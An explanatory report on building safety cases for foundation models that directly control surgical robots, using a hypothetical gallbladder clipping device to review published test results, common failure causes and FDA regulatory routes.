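# Safety cases for foundation models that directly control medical devices

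## What a safety case is and what it means for a model to control a medical device

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms, and a regulator or other outside reviewer then looks for flaws in them. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to 1965, when the British nuclear industry adopted it in response to the 1957 Windscale fire. British offshore oil production and railways followed after the fatal accidents of the late 1980s. The regulator sets a safety goal, and the company chooses how to meet it and has to defend that choice. This suits technologies that change faster than anyone can write detailed rules for them, such as surgical robots run by large learned models.

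A review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan found that safety cases can become a paperwork exercise. Habli and colleagues concede that there is little robust evidence that requiring safety cases works as a way of regulating, and that industries mostly adopt them because the approach looks sensible. A finished safety case therefore proves little by itself, and its argument must also withstand attempts to refute it.

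### The parts of a safety case

The claim is the statement that the writer wants the reader to accept. The context fixes the conditions under which it is supposed to hold, the evidence consists of test results, analyses and records, and the argument explains why that evidence supports that claim. Here is a very small case for an invented insulin pump that sets its own dose:

- Claim: the pump will not give a dangerous overdose if its glucose sensor fails.
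- Context: adults with type 1 diabetes, at home, using the sensor sold with the pump.
- Argument: a separate circuit stops delivery when readings are missing or implausible, and too little insulin can flow before then to cause harm.
- Evidence: bench tests in which engineers disconnected the sensor or corrupted its signal, and clinical data on the largest dose that got through.

A reviewer might ask what happens if a sensor's readings drift slowly upwards. The readings would be wrong but plausible, so the circuit would let the pump keep dosing, and none of the listed tests covers this. The company would then have to narrow the claim or find more evidence.

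A full safety case uses many such pieces to support one top claim. In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) start from the claim that an autonomous system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. They split it into one claim about operation inside the defined context and another about what happens outside it. The second claim is hard to avoid in surgery, because the patient may already be on the operating table when their anatomy turns out to be unusual.

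### Foundation models and the control cycle

A foundation model is a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks, such as the language models behind chatbots. Habli and colleagues note that developers create these general-purpose models without explicitly considering the final system that will contain them. This complicates a safety case, which is always about a particular use. For example, a company building a surgical device may start from a model that another developer trained on web images, text and recordings of ordinary robot arms, and train it further on surgery.

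A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a foundation model that takes images and instructions and outputs robot movements, which *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes as coupling vision and language directly to action. A policy is the learned rule that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Earlier researchers typically trained a separate policy for each task, such as suturing or moving pegs. *Trajectory Divergence Horizon Decision for Reliable Dual-Arm Surgical Subtask Manipulation* (2026) explains that a VLA combines many tasks in a single policy that the user directs with language. RT-2, an early VLA, output its movements as text tokens, the word fragments from which a language model builds sentences. This made it easier to apply knowledge from the web to controlling a robot arm.

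*SurgVLA-Bench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) tested four VLAs in a simulator for keyhole surgery, and its set-up shows what happens in one control cycle. The camera supplies a picture, in this case only 224 by 224 pixels. The model converts this picture and an instruction, such as to pick up a piece of gauze, into numbers. From these it computes a movement command, typically a small shift and rotation of the instrument tip and a value for opening or closing the jaws. The robot's ordinary control software translates the command into joint movements, and the motors carry them out. The next picture shows the result, and the cycle repeats. The training data contained just over 800 recordings with about 40,000 frames in all, so a simple task took roughly fifty cycles.

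The models differ in how they produce the command. OpenVLA generates it piece by piece, much as a chatbot generates a sentence. Others, such as π0, use flow matching, which starts with random numbers and refines them in steps into a smooth movement. Because the starting numbers are random, the same picture can lead to slightly different movements on different runs. The basic cycle doesn't check whether a command makes anatomical sense, so engineers have to add any such check.

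### Advising, proposing and controlling

Medical devices use learned models in several ways, and most of them fall short of control.

A model can advise a person, who decides what to do with its output. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), gives the example of software that tracks surgical instruments in the camera image and marks on the screen where one left the view. If the mark is wrong, the surgeon can ignore it.

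A model's output can also be an input to a fixed algorithm that determines what the device does. For example, a learned model might find the instrument tip in the camera image, and a short formula written by engineers might then turn the camera towards it. Moon Surgical's Maestro, another of Agler's examples, seems close to this. Its learned algorithms recognise and track the instruments, and the system moves the camera to keep a chosen one in the centre. With a formula between the model and the camera, engineers can cap the camera's speed and range and show that the cap holds whatever the model outputs.

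In direct control, the model outputs the movement or dose itself, and the motors follow those numbers. Agler lists the resulting risk that the machine may carry out an error before the user can interrupt it.

A runtime monitor, a separate component that can block or stop the model's commands, can make it harder to tell whether a model is proposing or controlling. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* summarises IEC/TR 60601-4-1, a technical report on medical electrical equipment, as dividing autonomy into four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it and monitoring it. When a model advises, it generates options and a clinician selects one. When it proposes, the fixed algorithm selects one. Under direct control, the network generates and selects in a single computation, leaving only monitoring to people and other software. A monitor that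 refuses some commands leaves the model in control of all the others, so the safety case still has to address the model's own behaviour.

The same questions help with news reports. *Humanoid Robots Perform World-First Surgeries Without Doctors Present in Medical Breakthrough* (Curl, 2026) is about robots that operated on pigs (ABC News, *Humanoid robots make history, perform 2 surgeries in pigs for 1st time*, 2026). Surgeons controlled every move remotely, so no model selected any actions.

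### Levels of autonomy

A device's autonomy is separate from whether a learned model controls it. Agler defines autonomous medical devices as those that can perform certain tasks or make decisions with limited or no human intervention. Her examples include insulin pumps that adjust delivery automatically, implanted cardiac devices that detect and correct abnormal rhythms, imaging systems that help find abnormalities, and surgical robots with autonomous assistance features. An insulin pump that works alone all night on a formula engineers wrote is highly autonomous but contains no foundation model.

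Most authors use a six-level scale for surgical robots, which Yang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery*, credit to an earlier group. The wording varies by author, but the levels are roughly as follows.

| Level | Name | Who does what |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The surgeon does everything |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The surgeon controls the instruments continuously; the robot steadies, scales or limits the motion |
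| 2 | Task autonomy | The robot carries out a specific task that the surgeon has set, under supervision |
| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot works out a plan for this patient; the surgeon approves it and watches the robot carry it out |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot performs a whole procedure with little human involvement |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot operates with no human involved |

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) classified the 49 surgical robots it found in FDA records from 2015 to 2023 by autonomy level, from 1 to 5. It put 42 at level 1, four at level 2 and three at level 3.

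Authors disagree about which autonomy level particular machines belong to. Lee and colleagues place a robot that mills bone for joint implants at level 3. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place the same kind of milling at level 4 and regard the heart pacemaker as effectively level 5, though they note that this autonomy is programmed rather than learned. Robots that a surgeon drives from a console are at level 1 for Lee and colleagues and at level 0 in *Clinical applications of artificial intelligence in robotic surgery*. Because the classifications vary this much, a level number alone gives weak support to a safety case. A reviewer can check the longer description that *Toward Autonomous Clinics* recommends, which states separately what the robot can execute, what the AI can recommend, how far the work proceeds without human input, and who approves and overrides.

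In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI, meaning models that produce varied outputs such as text or images. It suggests a shorter scale with four kinds of activity, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists as giving information without directing anyone, directing an action, taking an action under a professional's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. A second axis measures how bad the consequences of a wrong output would be. In the agency's example, reported by MedTech Dive, software that independently prescribes antibiotics for strep throat may carry a different risk from software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

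### Written software and learned policies

Developers of conventional safety-critical software rely heavily on tracing. As Hawkins and colleagues describe it, the team sets safety requirements at each level of the design, links each one to the level above, assigns it to a component, and gathers evidence at each level that the component meets it. In the insulin pump, the requirement to stop when readings disappear leads to one module, a few lines of code in it, and a test of those lines. A reviewer should be able to trace any requirement to code, and any line of code back to the requirement that explains why it is there.

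Nobody can do this with a policy learned from demonstrations. Developers record experts performing the task, then adjust a network's weights, often billions of them, until its output resembles the expert's next movement. No weight or group of weights stands for a rule such as "never clip the main bile duct". If the policy appears to follow that rule, it does so because the experts in the recordings never broke it, and it may stop doing so in a scene unlike any in the recordings.

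Small changes can have effects that no requirement would predict. When Sun and colleagues replaced "pick up" with "lift" in the instruction for a simulated gauze task, π0.5 succeeded less often, while OpenVLA was little affected. In software written by hand, an engineer could look up whether "lift" was an accepted word. A policy's behaviour on one task can also depend on what else its developers taught it. A third model, SmolVLA, succeeded in 82% of trials after training on the gauze task alone but never completed it after training on three tasks together.

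Tracing can show that a team implemented a requirement correctly even when the requirement is wrong, and it can't reveal a hazard that everybody forgot. It is still fully usable for most of a robot that contains a VLA, including the motor control, the emergency stop and any runtime monitor. For the learned component, which Hawkins and colleagues leave to separate guidance, the safety argument has to rest on the training data, tests, and limits that the traceable parts impose. Tests alone are unlikely to be enough. According to MedTech Dive, the FDA's discussion paper acknowledges that generative AI devices may have too large a range of inputs and outputs to test. A model that takes camera images of living tissue as input has the same problem.

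### A running example: clipping and cutting in gallbladder removal

Our example is a hypothetical device for one step of gallbladder removal. The gallbladder is a small sac under the liver. The cystic duct connects it to the main bile duct, and the cystic artery supplies it with blood. Before removing the gallbladder, the surgeon closes the duct and the artery with small clips and cuts each between the clips. The main bile duct runs close by and can look like the cystic duct, and a misplaced clip or cut can badly injure the patient.

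The invented device is a VLA running on a commercial surgical robot. The surgeon exposes the duct and artery by driving the robot from the console as usual, then starts the model. The model places the clips and makes the cuts while the surgeon watches from the console and can take over. This is supervised autonomy, meaning that a device acts by itself while a clinician watches and can step in. It is also direct control, because the model's output moves the clip applier and the scissors. Its level of autonomy depends on the scale used. Lee and colleagues would probably call it level 2, since the surgeon has set a specific task. *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery* defines level 3 as a robot performing entire tasks by itself under a surgeon's oversight, which also fits. No company sells this device, and any figures given for it are assumptions.

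In 2025, researchers at Johns Hopkins University reported that their system, SRT-H, had clipped and cut these structures in eight gallbladders outside the body. But in hospitals, surgeons still control operations. *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room* (Nordqvist, September 2026) found that surgeons working with da Vinci robots control both camera and instruments from the console and remain responsible for the procedure. *Augmenting colonoscopy with artificial intelligence and robotic assistance*, a review from October, puts the robots in clinical use mostly at the lower levels of autonomy.

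Some robots are exceptions and do cut or drill patients by themselves. Any company that wants to call its device nothing new will cite them to a reviewer. These robots mill bone, or prepare the jaw for a dental implant, as *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* describes, by following a plan settled before the cutting starts, under a clinician's supervision. The invented device would have no such plan and would choose each movement from the latest picture. In *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) reviewed 220 studies of learned surgical control published up to March 2026 and found no report of a policy trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) operating autonomously in a living person.

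## What surgical foundation models have done in tests and how they fail

SRT-H, the Johns Hopkins system that clipped and cut in eight gallbladders outside the body, is the published experiment closest to the hypothetical device. But SRT-H is a policy trained only for this task. Foundation models have mostly attempted other tasks, such as suturing, and have failed more often. A company that wants to put a VLA in its device therefore can't rely on the SRT-H result and needs results from VLAs themselves.

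### Clipping and cutting with SRT-H

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits control of a da Vinci robot between two learned models. A high-level planner issues instructions in ordinary language, and a low-level policy turns each instruction into arm movements. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, an account of the work, the planner takes the last five frames from the endoscope (the surgical camera) every three seconds and outputs the next step, such as "place second clip on left tube". It also outputs a corrective instruction, such as to move the right arm to the right, and a flag that selects which of the two instructions goes to the low-level policy. That policy combines the instruction with images from the endoscope and two cameras on the robot's wrists, and outputs about two seconds of movement.

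For training data, the team recorded roughly 17 hours of people driving the robot through 17 steps on tissue from 34 pigs. According to the project's web page, *SRT-H* (2025), the operators sometimes deliberately put the robot in a bad position, such as a missed grasp, and then demonstrated how to recover. Both models contain small pretrained networks that process images or text, but everything SRT-H learned about moving surgical instruments came from these gallbladder recordings, so this report counts it as a narrow policy.

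SRT-H completed all 17 steps on all eight gallbladders. It corrected itself six times per procedure on average, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. The project's web page shows three of these corrections, made after the clip applier aimed at both tubes at once, after it overshot its target, and after the grasper missed the gallbladder. The corrections worked every time, but they suggest that the low-level policy went wrong about six times per operation and that success depended on the planner catching each error.

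The planner chose the right next step 97% of the time, set the flag correctly 95% of the time, and picked the right correction, out of 18 kinds, 70% of the time. If it also chose the right step 97% of the time during an operation, a planner that runs every three seconds would choose a wrong one about once every 100 seconds. That may do no harm if a better instruction arrives before the instrument has done anything permanent, such as making a cut.

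The robot still needed people for routine work, pausing while someone loaded clips or swapped the clip applier for the cutter, as a surgical nurse would. It was about 41% slower than an expert surgeon, though its movements were shorter and smoother. Axel Krieger, one of the researchers, told Science Friday that a supervising surgeon could always stop the robot and take over, but that nobody had to in the eight runs. Eight runs are far too few to establish a low failure rate.

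### GR00T-H and suturing

General-purpose foundation models did badly when researchers first tried them on surgery. On a suturing benchmark, VLAs including OpenVLA and π0 all did worse than ACT, a much smaller policy that learned only from the benchmark's own recordings. Nelson, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Open-H-Embodiment*, blamed a shortage of surgical data and assembled a dataset to address it. Open-H-Embodiment contains 780 hours of video with matching robot movements, from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. Nearly 500 hours come from operations on patients, almost all with one commercial robot, CMR Surgical's Versius. Gallbladder removal accounts for 172 hours.

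Nelson and colleagues then further trained NVIDIA's general robot model, GR00T-N1.6, on about 600 hours of surgical data. The result, GR00T-H, is a VLA and clearly a foundation model. Before each test, they fine-tuned it on a smaller set of recordings of the task, about six hours for suturing.

The main test was a complete suture in a silicone pad, with 20 trials per model. GR00T-H picked up the needle and passed it from one instrument to the other in all 20 trials. It then drove the needle through the pad in 12 and completed the suture with a tied knot in five (25%). ACT and the original GR00T-N1.6 each drove the needle through the pad in four trials, but neither completed a suture. A fourth model, LingBot-VA, also completed none.

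Broad surgical training seems to have helped most when conditions changed. GR00T-H succeeded in 54% of attempts at individual stages when the lighting was different and the wound shape was absent from the training data, compared with 30% for GR00T-N1.6 and 5% for ACT. It also needed less data, matching ACT at about 47% after fine-tuning on a third of the suturing recordings. With all the recordings, it reached about 73%, compared with 50% for ACT.

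The researchers also tested GR00T-H on pork belly, dividing a full suture into 29 steps and trying each one ten times. The average success rate was 64%. They tested each step separately, so an error in one couldn't spoil the next, and the average doesn't measure how often the robot would finish a whole suture. GR00T-H succeeded in all ten attempts at each knot-tying step, but in only two of ten at one of the two thread-cutting steps and three of ten at the other. If those two steps fail independently, the chance of getting both right is 6%, before counting the other 27 steps. Cutting is half of what the invented device does, although cutting a clipped duct is a different task from cutting thread.

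VLAs can do better at simpler jobs. In *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained π0 on just 160 demonstrations to grab, pull and release the thread after each stitch, as a surgical assistant would. Working alongside a surgeon who did all the needle work, it completed 92% of stitches.

### Foundation models on the gallbladder

One experiment, *SurgVIL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested foundation models on part of the invented device's task. GR00T-H, π0 and ACT had to cut a clipped duct or artery without damaging anything nearby. The researchers trained one version of each model on 700 demonstrations with an artificial gallbladder, and a second version on those demonstrations plus 700 videos of cutting real pig tissue. The videos came from *ImitateCholec*, a public dataset of gallbladder procedures performed outside the body,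 and the researchers estimated the instrument's movements from the images alone.

Each version had 20 trials in each setting, and a person stopped any trial that looked likely to damage tissue and counted it as a failure. Adding the videos raised the average success rate by 42 percentage points on ordinary pig gallbladders and by 23 points on abnormal ones, where the duct and artery had switched places or still had tissue covering them. On the artificial gallbladder, the difference was only three points. Two policies that look equally good on an artificial organ can therefore perform very differently on real tissue, so a safety case that relies on results from artificial organs needs some other reason to expect them to carry over. Chen and colleagues say that even with the videos, the success rate on real tissue was well below its maximum.

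### Simulated surgery and bone cutting

SurgVLA-Bench, a simulator study by Sun and colleagues, compared four VLAs. In one task, the model had to clip a particular segment of a vessel when several candidates were in view. The table gives the share of 50 simulated trials in which each model succeeded.

| Task | OpenVLA | π0 | π0.5 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up gauze | 36% | 76% | 78% | 0% |
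| Pick up a needle | 2% | 0% | 8% | 8% |
| Cauterise a target site | 76% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pick up gauze among similar objects | 8% | 0% | 36% | 0% |
| Pick up a needle among similar objects | 2% | 4% | 10% | 0% |
| Clip the correct vessel segment | 72% | 6% | 14% | 10% |
| Pick up an object and place it | 0% | 56% | 12% | 0% |
| Stop bleeding with gauze | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |

No model did well at every task. OpenVLA did best at clipping and cauterising but never moved an object to a set place, while π0's results were nearly the reverse. Success at one surgical task therefore doesn't show that a model is competent at another. The simulator also simplifies contact by attaching an object to the gripper once position and movement meet certain conditions, so its success rates are weak evidence of whether a real instrument would hold the object.

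Bone is easier for a robot to work on because it hardly deforms and cameras can track markers fixed to it. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general vision-language model, on data from 21 knee replacement operations. Like RT-2, the resulting model outputs its actions as text, here commands to move, align or cut. Software blocks invalid sequences, such as a cut before the saw has aligned.

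In seven bench runs on artificial bone, ArthroCut made four of the six standard cuts successfully every time and the other two in four runs out of seven. The overall success rate was 86%, but all six cuts succeeded in at most four of the seven runs. Without extra inputs, the same underlying model had a success rate of 5%. Live data, including the tracked positions of the bones and saw, raised this to 68%, and adding the patient's scans and the surgical plan raised it to 86%. Relying on these inputs also makes ArthroCut sensitive to sensor drift and to the temporary loss of a tracking marker.

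### Live animals

A team at the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) tested learned control in a live animal in 2025. CUHK (2025) reported that the system held tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped a blood vessel. Foundation models interpreted the endoscope picture and estimated depth, but a narrower policy chose the movements. That policy had learned by trial and error in a simulator and, according to CUHK's *The surgeon's third hand* (2025), had no further training on the physical robot. The university's announcements don't give the number of attempts or failures, so we can't tell from them how often the clipping works.

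In September 2026, Yee, Oh and colleagues went further in *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, using a robot to remove the appendix from live rabbits. They attached sensors to a surgeon's ordinary hand-held instruments, recorded 849 demonstrations on four rabbits, and trained a policy to control two robot arms. The policy contains a large pretrained image network but learned its movements only from these recordings, so it is again narrower than a VLA. The policy then operated on four other rabbits, including cutting with an electrically heated instrument, and completed the operation in three, taking 15 to 34 seconds each time. All four survived the week of observation.

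In these "autonomous" operations, the surgeon still placed the instruments, handed control to the policy, and used keypresses to indicate the stage of the operation. In the fourth rabbit, one arm started from an awkward joint position, and a conventional software limit stopped it before the policy could act. The surgeon finished that operation by hand.

Yee and colleagues also fine-tuned GR00T-H for the appendix task and ran it in a simulator. None of the 24 saved versions closed the jaws on tissue, whereas the narrower policy completed the full approach in 81% of runs. The comparison was uneven because the narrower policy received the current stage as an input from the simulator and GR00T-H did not. Still, GR00T-H led on suturing but achieved nothing useful on this operation, and the invented device would also perform a different operation.

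### Causes of failure

The observed failures have six main causes: misread anatomy, misjudged depth or contact, drift after a small error, wrong step order, unfamiliar instruments or lighting, and misread instructions. A single failure can have several causes.

Misreading anatomy matters most for the clipping device. Chen and colleagues saw policies approach the wrong tubular structure after training only on the artificial gallbladder. SRT-H aimed its clip applier at two tubes at once. In the simulator, three of the four VLAs clipped the correct vessel segment in at most 14% of trials. The training labels may also be too crude. SRT-H's instructions identify a tube by its position, such as "left tube", which doesn't distinguish the cystic duct from the main bile duct.

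Even when a policy moves toward the right structure, it may get the distance wrong. Chen and colleagues report needle pick-ups at the wrong depth, and Wang and colleagues name depth perception as a priority for clinical use. Even a small depth error can cause failure. Yee and colleagues found that training their policy on recordings with unaligned sensor timings, which put the instrument's depth off by about 2.7 mm, reduced the share of simulated runs with a successful lift from 81% to 19%. Policies can also fail when handling objects or tissue. OpenVLA often reached the gauze without closing the gripper properly, and GR00T-H opened the wound in pork belly only four times in ten.

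Small errors also build up. A slightly bad grip on the needle leads to a worse angle at the next step, which may then put the policy in a position its training data hardly covers. This probably explains much of the decline from 20 to 12 to 5 in the GR00T-H suturing trials. The recovery demonstrations in SRT-H address this problem, and the SRT-H team argues that building in recovery is more realistic than eliminating every error.

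The clearest evidence on step order comes from the rabbit experiments. The researchers built a model to recognise the stage of the operation from video, so that the surgeon wouldn't have to. On rabbit tissue outside the body, it typically jumped to the final stage within about ten seconds, and it couldn't correct the error because it could only move forward through the stages. In live rabbits, its output matched the surgeon's judgement only 24.6% of the time, and the surgeon set the stage by keypress instead. The three successful operations therefore provide no evidence that the system can determine when to cut without the surgeon.

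Unfamiliar equipment or lighting can make a policy perform worse even when nothing about the patient has changed. During the suturing tests, the instruments wore down and the team had to replace wrist cameras with slightly different ones. ACT then performed below its earlier published results, while GR00T-H still completed a quarter of its sutures. More data doesn't necessarily help if it all looks the same. When Chen and colleagues doubled the number of practice-pad demonstrations for a needle task, performance on real tissue fell. However, SRT-H kept working when researchers changed its starting position and added blood-like dye, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

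Of the causes of failure, misread instructions are perhaps the easiest to control. Besides the trouble with "lift", π0.5 did worse when Sun and colleagues gave it more detailed instructions, such as one to pick up the gauze and not the needle. The maker of the clipping device could fix the wording of every instruction and test only those wordings. This wouldn't help with a design like SRT-H, in which one model writes instructions for another and may write the wrong one.

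Developers may miss all of these failures if they check only how closely the model's movements match the expert's on held-out recordings, the usual measure of training progress. When Yee and colleagues retrained more of their policy's image network, its movements matched the expert's more closely, but the share of simulated runs in which an instrument strained dangerously against its entry port rose from 6% to 69%.

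### What tests outside the body leave out

Apart from the live-animal work, SRT-H and GR00T-H have the strongest results on real tissue described here, but all of that tissue came from dead animals. Such tissue doesn't bleed. Dye can imitate the colour of blood, but it doesn't well up from a cut and cover the structure the robot is about to clip. Breathing doesn't move the target between images, and neighbouring organs don't slide into view. Dead tissue can also differ from living tissue in stiffness. Nelson and colleagues say that they don't know how GR00T-H would perform on living tissue, and that it can't detect or respond to unexpected events such as tearing, instrument failure or patient movement.

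Some harms can't appear in tests on dead tissue. A clip on a dead artery never has to hold against blood pressure, and a small burn or a bile leak may only make a patient ill days later. Yee and colleagues used live rabbits, so they could look for delayed harm, but they did so for only a week.

These tests also include little unusual anatomy. Patients who need their gallbladder removed often have inflamed or scarred tissue, while the pigs that supply laboratories are mostly healthy. Chen and colleagues made a useful attempt to fill this gap by including switched and partly covered ducts, but these are only two kinds of variation.

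It is also unclear how much training on dead tissue helps a policy operate on living tissue. Yee and colleagues trained their rabbit policy both from scratch and from a version already trained on dead rabbits. The earlier training reduced prediction error when they used only a quarter of the recordings from live rabbits. With half or all of the recordings, it made almost no difference, and both versions passed the same checks before surgery.

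## What the FDA and other regulators ask for

Tests on dead tissue and a few live rabbits can't show that a clipping device is safe in people, so its maker eventually needs a regulator's permission to use it on patients. In the United States, that regulator is the FDA. It has no final guidance for surgical robots whose movements a foundation model chooses, so the maker would have to rely on general device law, a draft guidance on surgical robots, a discussion paper on generative AI, and the FDA's past decisions on other devices. US law doesn't require a safety case for a surgical robot, although the FDA has asked makers of infusion pumps for one. The maker must still support its safety claims with evidence whichever regulatory route it takes, and a safety case is one way to organise that evidence.

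### Routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate risk) and Class III (high risk). The class largely determines how a company gets permission to sell a device.

| Route | Which devices | What the company has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | Mostly Class II devices that resemble one already on the market, called the predicate | The device has the same intended use as the predicate, is as safe and effective, and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness |
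| De Novo classification | New devices of low or moderate risk that have no predicate | A defined set of controls, such as particular tests and labelling, gives reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective |
| Premarket approval (PMA) | Class III devices | Scientific evidence about this device, usually including a clinical trial, gives that assurance |

A new device without a predicate starts in Class III, whatever its risk. Under De Novo, the company asks the FDA to move it to a lower class. If the FDA agrees, it creates a new device classification with its own regulatory controls, and competitors can use the device as their predicate.

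The da Vinci surgical robot was originally a Class III device. According to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, an industry guide, the FDA later advised Intuitive, the robot's maker, to switch from premarket approval to a 510(k), and then cleared the robot as Class II. The guide describes this as the precedent for all later surgical robots, but it also lists five that went through the De Novo pathway instead. One of them, AquaBeam, removes prostate tissue with a water jet, following a contour the surgeon has marked on an ultrasound image. A robot that cuts soft tissue by itself can therefore reach the US market without premarket approval, at least when a surgeon has marked the cut beforehand.

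### The search for a predicate

The obvious predicate for the clipping device is the robot it runs on. MedDeviceGuide reports that in December 2025 the FDA expanded the permitted uses of one da Vinci model, the SP, to include gallbladder removal. The FDA still regulates da Vinci equipment as a surgeon's tool. A March 2026 clearance letter in Innolitics' *da Vinci Force Feedback Instruments* (2026) puts the instruments in Class II under the regulation "Endoscope and accessories". According to Innolitics' *da Vinci SP Surgical System (SP1098); da Vinci E-200 Generator*, the surgeon controls the SP's instruments from a console with hand controls and foot pedals.

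A company could argue that its device has the same intended use as a surgeon-controlled robot, since both remove gallbladders. But the FDA would probably want to know how often the model mistakes the main bile duct for the cystic duct, whether it stops when it can't tell them apart, and how quickly the surgeon can take over. Nobody had to ask these questions about a robot that moves only when the surgeon does, so they count as different questions of safety, and a 510(k) fails if a device raises them.

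AquaBeam and the bone-milling robots cut by themselves, but they operate on other organs and follow a plan. The company can't combine them with da Vinci, taking the intended use from one predicate and the technology from another, because the FDA's 2014 guidance on 510(k)s rejects such "split predicates". The FDA has cleared UpDoc, a device containing a language model, but that doesn't help the company because UpDoc is a narrow software function that works under a clinician's supervision and moves no instruments.

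In a white paper on AI regulation, SAGES, an American society of gastrointestinal and endoscopic surgeons, argues that regulators designed device classes for products with fixed functions, and that surgical instruments with sensors and some autonomy don't fit well into them.

The clipping device would therefore probably need De Novo classification or premarket approval. De Novo seems the more natural request for a device with one narrow task and a surgeon watching. To get it, the company would have to show that specific controls, such as a monitor that blocks clips outside an area the surgeon has marked, make the risk moderate. If the FDA concluded that no such controls were good enough, the device would stay in Class III and need premarket approval. The published success rates of foundation models in surgery make this quite likely, so a sensible company would plan for premarket approval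 and ask the FDA which route to take in a pre-submission meeting before designing its trial.

### Permission for the first human study

Before any of this, the company has to test the device on people, and it needs an investigational device exemption (IDE) to ship an unauthorised device to hospitals for a study. If the device poses a significant risk, meaning a potential for serious harm to a participant's health, safety or welfare, both the FDA and an ethics board at the hospital have to approve the study. A device that could clip the wrong duct clearly poses a significant risk. The IDE application has to report all earlier laboratory, animal and clinical tests, including those with unfavourable results.

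The FDA also has a programme for early feasibility studies, which usually begin with fewer than ten patients. The first safety case for the clipping device would therefore only need to support a much smaller claim than the one needed for sale. It might cover ten patients without inflammation, operated on at one hospital by surgeons who helped develop the device and approve every clip before it closes. The company would need new evidence to remove each of these restrictions.

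### The draft guidance on surgical robots

In late September 2026 the FDA published a 50-page draft guidance on what companies should submit for robotically assisted surgical devices. *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (Kelly, 2026) lists the guidance's main topics as system stability and latency, control of instrument motion and position, visualisation, software, wireless technology, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training. The guidance applies to all types of robotic systems, according to *FDA shares draft guidance for cardiovascular surgical robots* (Fornell, 2026).

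Most of these topics concern the robot that the model controls, and the company could probably reuse much of the robot maker's evidence. But some topics mean something different once a model gives the commands. Latency in an ordinary surgical robot is the delay between the surgeon's hand movement and the instrument's. In the clipping device, it also includes the time the model needs to turn a picture into a movement. If that takes 0.3 seconds and the instrument moves at 10 mm per second (both assumed figures), the tip travels 3 mm before it responds to anything new in the picture. This is about the size of the depth error that spoiled most of the simulated lifts in the rabbit work.

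Tests of motion control have a more basic gap, because they establish only that an instrument goes where the command sends it. A robot could pass all of them and still put a clip on the wrong duct. Surgeons who supervise the device also need different training. They have to learn how it tends to fail and when to step in, which they don't learn by operating from the console.

Kelly's list of topics doesn't include autonomy, and the FDA announced a separate workshop on autonomy at the same time. The safest reading is that the draft covers what the agency expects of the robot, and that a company should expect further questions about the model.

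*Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*, from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that industry and patient groups want the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, align the draft with its other guidance, and address questions about animal testing and simulation. Animal testing and simulation matter most for a learned controller. Because dead tissue and simulators leave so much out, the clipping device depends more on live-animal tests than a surgeon-driven robot does. If the final guidance relaxed animal testing for surgical robots in general, the maker of the clipping device would be unwise to do less of it.

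Guidance on surgical robots is one of the FDA's priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even final guidance generally doesn't bind companies. In the FDA's usual wording, which Innolitics reproduces from another draft, "should" means the agency recommends something but doesn't require it. In practice, a company that departs from a recommendation will have to explain why.

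### The December 2026 workshop on autonomous robots

The FDA held a workshop on autonomous and remotely operated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. The agency's announcement, *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), invited manufacturers, clinicians, patients and others to describe their experience with robots that interact with patients, to help the agency weigh benefits against risks. According to RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, the FDA has authorised more than 50 robotic systems, and developments in several fields have sped up progress in the autonomous capabilities of such devices.

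The workshop collected views and set no requirements. It paired autonomy with remote operation, which is a little awkward for the clipping device. In remote surgery a person still chooses every movement, and the main new danger is a slow or broken connection. An autonomous robot can choose the wrong movement even when the connection is perfect. Both kinds of robot need a plan for when the surgeon can't intervene in time, so evidence about how remote robots behave after losing their connection could help companies building autonomous ones.

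### The discussion paper on generative AI

The FDA's most detailed thinking about models of this kind is in *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a 30-page discussion paper with 26 questions, published on 18 August 2026. The paper isn't guidance. The FDA states on its page for the paper that it is not proposing any policy or communicating what evidence it expects, and that it hasn't addressed whether its existing legal powers cover the ideas. A safety case can borrow from the paper, but it would be wrong to present that as compliance with any requirement or guidance.

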